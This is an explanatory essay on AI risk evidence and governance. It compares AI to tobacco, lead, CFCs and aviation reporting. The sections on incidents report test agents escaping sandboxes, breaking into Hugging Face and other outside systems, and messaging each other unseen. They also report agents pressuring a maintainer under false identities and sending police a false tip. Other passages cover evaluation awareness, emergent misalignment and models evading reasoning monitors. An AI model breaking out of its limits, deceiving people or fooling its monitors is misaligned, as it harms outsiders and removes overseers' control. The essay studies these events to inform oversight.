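A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a person or computer can grade. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tracks its progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's staff estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half.

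The estimate is less precise than METR's 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about how task difficulty varies moved the estimate to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Cigarette makers similarly used ventilated filters to tune their products to tests.

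Like the tar rating, the index allows comparisons because all models are given much the same test, but it measures only part of what matters. METR mainly concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast "on well-specified tasks," and much of the work in a laboratory, such as deciding which experiment to run next, is not well specified. The one-line summary of a story by AP (2026) left out the limit to well-specified tasks, much as newspapers in 1926 left out the warnings in the official study of leaded gasoline.

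Other benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest. A 2024 study found that many tests of a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general capability. The cigarette tar rating had a similar flaw because it grouped many chemicals together.

AI benchmarks become less useful as models improve, whereas a smoking machine could still be used to distinguish strong cigarettes from weak ones after 40 years. Once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is better or how fast they are improving. By August 2026, this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of whether its models could automate research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

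### Forecasts and ozone models

Molina and Rowland calculated what CFCs would do to ozone before anyone had observed a loss. Cotra (2026) does something similar with METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

Cotra starts from the finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Their capability depends on the computing power used in training and on the methods for using it. If AI is speeding up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate to double. She puts the speedup in methods at two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the overall speedup and AI's share of it.

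Finding better methods takes both labor (L) and computing power for experiments (C). Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery, S, follows:

S ∝ L^½ × C^½

If C stays the same, making S two to three times larger requires L to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she suggests that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labor by about ten. If this continues to compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

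The result depends heavily on labor's exponent. To make discovery 2.5 times as fast, labor has to grow 9.9 times if the exponent is 0.4, 6.3 times if it is 0.5, and 4.6 times if it is 0.6. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff, when asked informally, said AI made them about 12 times faster. But they answered with emoji in the company's chat system, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

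Ozone forecasts were also sensitive to a few uncertain reaction rates, but those rates were fixed, and any competent laboratory could measure them again. The exponent in Cotra's model, by contrast, is a simplification of how a company does research, and it could change as AI takes over more of the work.

The ozone models also left out the reactions on icy particles that helped cause the Antarctic hole. An AI forecast could similarly leave out something that will slow progress, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Forecasts can also be too low. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

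Cotra's extrapolation will be much easier to check than the ozone forecasts, which predicted no measurable global loss for decades. It is wrong if nothing like superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. But if it is right, there is no time for the two-year wait the National Academy of Sciences recommended for CFCs.

Anthropic's safety policy allows it to act on a forecast. The policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its initial public offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

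### Developers' reports and company-funded research

In its August 2026 report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in that version and said the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

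METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

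The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it mattered because the threshold was 2, so "not yet" suggested a margin of safety. The public report was not plainly false, and SiliconANGLE notes that it also said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. But a reader would have been more reassured than the company's own staff were.

The tobacco industry also had a gap between what companies told the public and what their staff wrote in private, and it was the clearest sign of the industry's bad faith. Anthropic's gap was much smaller, and the company had given the private version to METR, an outside group, which described the difference less than three months after the report came out. The first studies of the tobacco companies' internal documents appeared four decades after the companies' Frank Statement.

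METR (2026) had found other weaknesses in Anthropic's previous report, from February. It objected that a survey of how staff used the model was too small and badly framed, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, because its own tests and the model's public record supported it. Without this other evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

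#### Who controls the evidence

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. The Ethyl Corporation had a similar power over the Bureau of Mines study in 1924. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology. The main difference is that METR told its readers about the veto, while the bureau kept even the word "lead" out of its letters.

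METR took no payment for its larger study that autumn apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it controlled its own methods and conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

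Publishing the details might increase the risk, which is a better reason for withholding them than any the tobacco companies had. Withholding them is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let someone other than the company decide who sees it.

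Kehoe's laboratory was for decades almost the only source of new data on safe levels of lead, and AI companies have a similar monopoly on data about their unreleased models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors get secure access to such data. They describe four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the first. They consider the top two not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

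The comparison with lead and tobacco is weakest on incentives. A lead company had nothing to gain from exaggerating the danger of its product. An AI company may want regulators to believe that its models are under control and investors to believe that they are improving extraordinarily fast. The same figure for acceleration can alarm regulators and attract investors, so it is hard to guess whether a company would overstate or understate it.

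Anthropic has also published bad news about itself, and the cigarette companies volunteered nothing comparable. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that behave in ways their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed a gap in one of its safety filters that it had failed to notice for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes such voluntary disclosures but adds that his favorable view assumes the company is not leaving out the worst.

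### Model organisms and animal experiments

Some AI researchers deliberately give a model a harmful trait to study the effects, much as cancer researchers in the 1950s painted tar on mice.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it about subjects unrelated to programming. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

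The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave an innocent reason for it, such as a computer security class. This copy gave almost no misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the apparent bad intent in the examples, rather than the code itself, caused the change. AI researchers can copy a model and change one thing at a time, so they can test causes more cleanly than Doll and Hill could with smokers.

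The experiment also avoided the biggest weakness of the mouse studies, because GPT-4o was a product that people were using. But the training was artificial. No sensible developer would deliberately use thousands of such examples, so the experiment could not show how often ordinary training makes a model misaligned. The share of misaligned answers also depended on the questions, and was about 6 percent on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance.

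In a risk demonstration, researchers who want to know whether a model can deceive people may try many instructions and settings until one works. Success proves that the model can deceive people under those conditions, which is useful for anyone designing safeguards, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so unprompted. A test in which the model behaves well is also limited, because someone else might find instructions that lead it to deceive.

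Model organisms may be most useful for testing remedies. When researchers put a harmful trait into a model, they know it is there and can check whether an inspection finds it or further training removes it. Doctors test treatments on deliberately infected animals for the same reason. But a method that works on an artificial trait may fail on one that developed during ordinary training.

### Models that recognize a test

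Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem that researchers measuring the hazards of cigarettes and CFCs did not face. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered it while investigating a test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario with several models, the newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

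The newer models may be safer, may behave better when a scenario looks like a test, or both. Counting attacks cannot distinguish these explanations. The institute also found that telling the original model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attacks, even though, when asked separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore a poor proxy for its behavior.

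Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently when they detected a test, but engineers had written the software to do this, so investigators could look for the code and regulators could punish the company. An AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look different from real use. In that case, there may be no specific line of code to remove, and nobody may have broken a rule.

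Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars in ordinary driving. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models at work, including the reasoning that many of them write out before they act. The institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that such monitoring is getting less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace this monitoring.

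### What a thousand clean trials can show

Suppose that a developer tests a model 1,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true failure rate is p, and each trial is independent, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a model fails 0.3 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. By the usual statistical standard, 1,000 trials without a failure are therefore compatible with any failure rate up to about 0.3 percent, which would mean as many as 3,000 failures in a million uses. A developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show, by the same standard, that a model fails less than once in a million uses.

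Even the 0.3 percent figure holds only if the trials resemble real use. If the model detects that 800 of the 1,000 trials are tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 200 are informative. The record is then compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5 percent, or 15,000 failures in a million uses. If the model detects every test, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

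A long run of successes can mislead experienced engineers too. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. By the same calculation, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

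Testing is still useful. If a model completes 1,000 realistic trials without a failure, its failure rate is very unlikely to be as high as 5 percent, and that may be enough for a model that only drafts emails. But the same result does not show that a model is safe if millions of people use it or if its failures could be catastrophic.

### A changing product with no known substitute

Doll and Hill had time to count deaths because the doctors they studied smoked broadly similar products for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models came out on November 5, almost four months later. If progress was twice as fast as before, the company had made more than seven months of progress at the old rate in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire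 when the conditions behind them change.

Because AI models are replaced quickly, slow, careful studies are less useful than they were for smoking. By the end of a five-year study of one model, hardly anyone would still be using it. Researchers need to find out which results carry over from one model to the next, whereas ozone chemists could assume that chlorine would behave the same way the following year.

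Finding a problem may also not lead to a fix if there is no safe substitute. Makers of spray cans could switch to other propellants, and refiners could raise octane without lead. For some jobs, a developer can replace a misaligned model with an older or weaker one, or with ordinary software. But nobody has shown how to build a model that matches the most capable ones and is reliably free of misalignment. In this respect AI is closer to cigarettes, which had no harmless substitute when evidence of their harm emerged.

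A proposed remedy would also be hard to check. Chemists could verify that a new propellant contained no chlorine, but a developer that retrains a misaligned model has to use evaluations to find out whether the retraining worked. A model that has only become better at recognizing evaluations might get the same results as a safe one.

Despite these difficulties, people can still limit what a model has access to, require human approval for important actions, or decide not to build or release it. These remedies reduce the hazard without fixing the misalignment, much as smoking bans protected bar staff without making cigarettes safer. Developers usually have to give something up to adopt them, so they are harder to get than a substitute that requires little sacrifice.

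### How much evidence should governments require?

Casper and colleagues argue that governments should not wait for strong proof of AI risks before making any rules, partly because companies hold much of the evidence. They print three quotations saying that the evidence is too weak to act, without naming the speakers, and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

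The quotations sound alike, but their similarity is weak evidence about AI. The National Academy of Sciences, which was not trying to protect the industry, also asked for more research on CFCs in 1976. People who said the evidence for vaccinating the whole United States against swine flu was too weak turned out to be right. A demand for proof is more suspicious when the people making it do not say what would count as proof and also control the data, as happened with lead.

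Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring documents or tests. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those produce the missing evidence.

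Casper and colleagues list 15 rules and institutions for gathering evidence about AI risks, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while Britain had adopted only one, a national AI institute. The burden on companies is mostly paperwork, though they also worry that the information could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if it did, it would be because the evidence had persuaded people.

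Their main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argues that governments should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting policies that commit them heavily. It also calls for research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues call its proposals too vague and object that five of its authors had company ties that the article did not list. The omission is a good reason to read the article more carefully, but it does not refute the article's argument.

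Marginal risk is a sensible test for misuse, because banning a chatbot's answer achieves little if a criminal could get the same information from a search engine. The test is less helpful for misalignment. A search engine has no aims of its own to compare with a model's, so almost all the risk from a misaligned model is marginal, and the concept does not help separate serious cases from trivial ones.

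The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want developers to test models before release and disclose more about them, and they acknowledge that tobacco companies used scientific uncertainty as an excuse. The dispute is over costly restrictions, such as stopping a release because of a danger nobody has yet observed.

One compromise is for companies or governments to decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. During the debate over the California bill, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued that governments should require companies to make and keep such "if-then commitments" but should not yet dictate the details. Such commitments would avoid the vagueness of DuPont's 1975 pledge on CFCs.

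Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in progress is a commitment of this type, and the dispute over 1.97 exposed a weakness in it. When a measurement is this uncertain, a company can honestly keep reporting that it has not reached the threshold long after it probably has. A stricter rule would require action as soon as the company could no longer rule out having crossed the threshold. That would cause more false alarms, but it would also give the company a reason to measure more precisely.

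Others suspect that the whole discussion of extreme risk serves AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that tobacco companies asked for more research on present harms, while AI companies draw attention to future ones. He notes that executives who called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 did not pause their own work. In his view, talk of catastrophe distracted politicians from discrimination and deepfakes, and helped companies present themselves as the only ones able to control the technology.

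Companies have this incentive, but we can't infer from it whether the danger is real. Chemists with no stake in aerosols predicted ozone loss, and people outside the AI companies also warn of catastrophe. The August report also does not fit Kayser-Bril's account well, since a company trying to exaggerate the power of its models would hardly have told the public less than its private report suggested. His argument is stronger against accepting voluntary promises, because companies that believe their own warnings have little reason to oppose binding rules.

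### Warning shots and a voluntary delay

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that governments would probably change little in response to a warning shot, a frightening AI accident that might persuade them where evaluations and forecasts had not. He pointed out that Covid-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Few people make money from that research, so banning it ought to be much easier than restricting AI. Since governments had not banned it even after a pandemic, he saw little hope that they would restrict AI after an accident.

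Covid-19 is an imperfect test because nobody has established that it came from a laboratory. Politicians could doubt that the research was to blame, whereas nobody doubted in 1974 that TWA flight 514 had flown into a mountain. But an AI accident could easily be as disputed as Covid-19. The developer would hold most of the evidence, and experts might disagree about whether the model was misaligned or misused. The 1974 crash also led to a rule within weeks because ground-proximity alarms already existed and one regulator could require them. Soares's pessimism is most justified if people wait for the accident before they start working on a remedy or decide who can impose it.

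On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its capabilities research.

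The announcement came less than four weeks after METR published its assessment, but the timing does not prove that the assessment caused the delay. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. Anthropic had also disclosed several incidents that year in which its models broke into real computer systems, and outsiders cannot check how much these influenced the decision.

The delay is a remedy only if it makes the next model less dangerous, which nobody can know until the company has trained and tested it. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Other developers had made no matching commitment. The EPA faced the same difficulty in 1980, when it proposed delaying deeper cuts in CFCs until other producing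 countries made them too.

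## AI incident reports and the aviation model

In 2026, AI models under test broke into companies' computer systems, tried to deceive the maintainer of a software project and sent police a false tip about a homicide. None of the published accounts describes a death or injury. Aviation's reporting system exists for events like these, which do little damage but could do much more if they happened again.

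### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, acting on their own over many steps, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. They got online anyway and searched for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13 and copied four private code repositories.

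Hugging Face caught the intruders without knowing whose they were. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI recognized its connection to the break-in only after an alert on its own systems on July 19, and admitted responsibility two days later.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account. The technical report, published in August, shows that OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents:

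- Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The agents began getting out another way the next day.

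OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations, the earliest in April. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

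Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents, which shows that an early report can describe events accurately but misjudge their cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed good evidence that their targets were real.

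Britain's AISI discovered its own incident on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or organizations. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents reused accounts that another had left behind, so the runs were not independent and these figures are a poor guide to how often each model misbehaves. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, but AISI's *Incident Report* notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

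The agents in AISI's test began acting on outsiders on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while OpenAI had tried to block such access, but the warning about how far such models would go to solve a test applied to both. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

| Incident | Who found it | Who disclosed it | Known harm |
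|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | Stolen credentials, internal data and private code |
| Three break-ins by Claude models, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic, July 30 | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records, malicious software on 15 systems |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model, January | Anthropic | Anthropic, September 9 | Unauthorized access to outside systems |
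| AISI tests, July | AISI | AISI, August 4 | None found |
| Visa forms and police tip, May to August | Anthropic | Anthropic, October 9 | 20 visa applications, none processed; one false tip |

Outsiders sometimes waited much longer for news. The false tip reached Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and did not tell the police until October. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two more slow disclosures. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian government health statistics portal, it took a month to notify the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

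### How the rules compare with aviation's

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, which take effect at the start of 2027, use essentially the same definition but shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

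No U.S. federal law clearly requires such reports. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called this "not optional." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the task force did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The task force then asked a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance.

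| Part of the system | American aviation | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone involved, voluntarily | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Threshold | Any safety problem | A "critical" incident in the states, a "serious" one in the EU |
| Near misses | Included | Only in voluntary federal guidance |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | Government bodies, some of which also enforce the rules |
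| Protection for reporters | Names removed; usually no penalty for accidental violations | A federal recommendation to limit liability for 12 months |
| Independent investigation | The NTSB investigates accidents | Outside groups, if the developer invites them |
| Fixing and sharing | NASA sends alerts and publishes reports, but cannot order a fix | The task force demands fixes but has stated no penalty; the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely |

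#### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI called the breach unprecedented, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research group. Fischer and Presta find that none of the year's breakouts clearly met that threshold.

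OpenAI notified the EU authorities, though it may not have had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Guidance from the Commission adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the law applies to such tests.

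A reporting threshold based on harm excludes near misses, which aviation investigators learn from. A rule like California's would not have required a report of the near miss that preceded the crash of TWA flight 514.

If near misses had counted and OpenAI's deadline had started with the June 27 alert, the report would have been due on July 12 under California's 15-day limit, the second day of the Hugging Face breach. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the breach began.

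Even a timely report might have changed nothing. OpenAI's own staff had the information in June and thought the test could continue. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not appreciate the importance of the agents' messages. Washington's controllers had a similar experience with helicopter Route 4. An outside body could have helped only if it had read the report within days and had the power to require an answer.

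A very low reporting threshold would create a different problem by producing too many irrelevant reports. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Closer review found only the four incidents already known, which involved seven test runs. If companies had to report every sign of internet access, regulators would receive more than a million reports for each test run involved in an incident.

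The federal guidance is more selective. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The incident need not harm outsiders. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service in June was probably already a control incident before they touched Hugging Face.

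#### Who receives the reports, and who investigates

NASA runs aviation's reporting system because the FAA can punish pilots. The White House task force has a similar problem, since one of its co-chairs runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Hoefer notes that a candid report would also help anyone suing the developer, because it would show what engineers knew and when.

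The task force seems to have recognized this. In mid-November it urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. About five weeks earlier, it had warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification." The recommendation is weaker than the protection for pilots, which is part of the FAA's rules. It also covers only regulatory liability, so victims could still sue.

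Outside investigations depend on the AI developers' consent, whereas the NTSB doesn't need an airline's invitation. OpenAI invited METR and the research group Redwood Research to examine its models' behavior. Anthropic gave METR broad access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI also intended to use METR. Relying on one nonprofit for all three cases is also risky because METR needs the same companies' cooperation for its other work.

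### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI makes seven recommendations to governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it
- specify what data developers must preserve
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
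- require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

Most of these bring AI closer to aviation, and the last goes further than NASA's system. Tracing agents is a problem aviation hardly has, because an airliner's identity is rarely in doubt. Hugging Face, however, spent days investigating an attack without knowing that it came from another AI company.

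*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that requiring reports only from the largest developers misses much of the danger. New York's law covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. But a small model that can spend money and send messages might do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

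Matias and Zhang also want the rules to cover open models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once someone else is running an open model, its original developer usually can't see what goes wrong and so can't report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone in the chain between the developer and the user.

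By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, too many for a regulator to check that every small business using one reported its failures. A compromise based on aviation could legally require large developers to report, as airlines must after an accident, and give everyone else a simple, confidential and voluntary channel like the one private pilots use.

### Objections to copying aviation

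Thousands of crews fly the same few types of aircraft, so one crew's report can help all the others. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and each has its own models and systems. Removing names from AI incident reports would also do little to hide their source, because readers could often guess the company from the details.

The companies are more alike than this objection suggests. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's break-ins, and Google's incident also happened during an outside lab's test. A warning about one test supplier could help every developer that uses it. Warnings are also easier to spread when there are few companies. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, which is the best evidence so far that sharing incidents works.

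Developers also have secrets to protect, including unreleased models and the identities of victims. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. Protecting secrets is therefore a poor reason to withhold a report from a government body that can keep it confidential, though it is a good reason not to publish everything.

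Published details could help attackers copy what the agents did. OpenAI reported the software flaws to the vendor and helped test fixes. This reduces the danger, but some organizations are slow to install updates. Many useful lessons can be shared without such details. For example, Hugging Face found that commercial AI models refused to help it analyze the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open model instead and advised other organizations to have one ready.

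The objection that seems most specific to AI is that a failure may not recur in the next model. Anthropic tested this with a simulated version of its most serious incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The failure therefore carried over to the newer models, at least in simulation.

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the main problem was faulty test environments, not the models, and that security standards several years old could have prevented it. This fits Anthropic's tests, which were misconfigured, better than AISI's, which had internet access by design. If he is right, the aviation comparison becomes stronger. A badly isolated test, like a misleading flight chart, will keep causing incidents with one model after another until somebody fixes it, and they can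 fix it without understanding why each model behaved as it did.

### What has followed so far

Some responses were remedies because they directly reduced the danger. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20, cut its research systems off from the service the agents had used to escape, and on July 25 stopped training and running the main model involved. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and has since tightened monitoring and set security requirements for outside partners.

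OpenAI blocked the test one day after the July 19 alert, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

Most of the evidence on whether these remedies work comes from the companies themselves, and some of it is discouraging. Anthropic found that its new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

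Other responses are still promises. When AISI published its report in August, it was still building tighter network controls and monitoring that could stop a test in progress. In September, six companies signed a White House accord committing them to internal controls and audits. Reuters reported on December 3 that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are set. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, including disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

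An audit also measures a hazard rather than remedying it, as do the investigations now under way. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23 and who was responsible for checking the network records. Casar also complained that the company had not answered the same question in August.

The European Commission's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).
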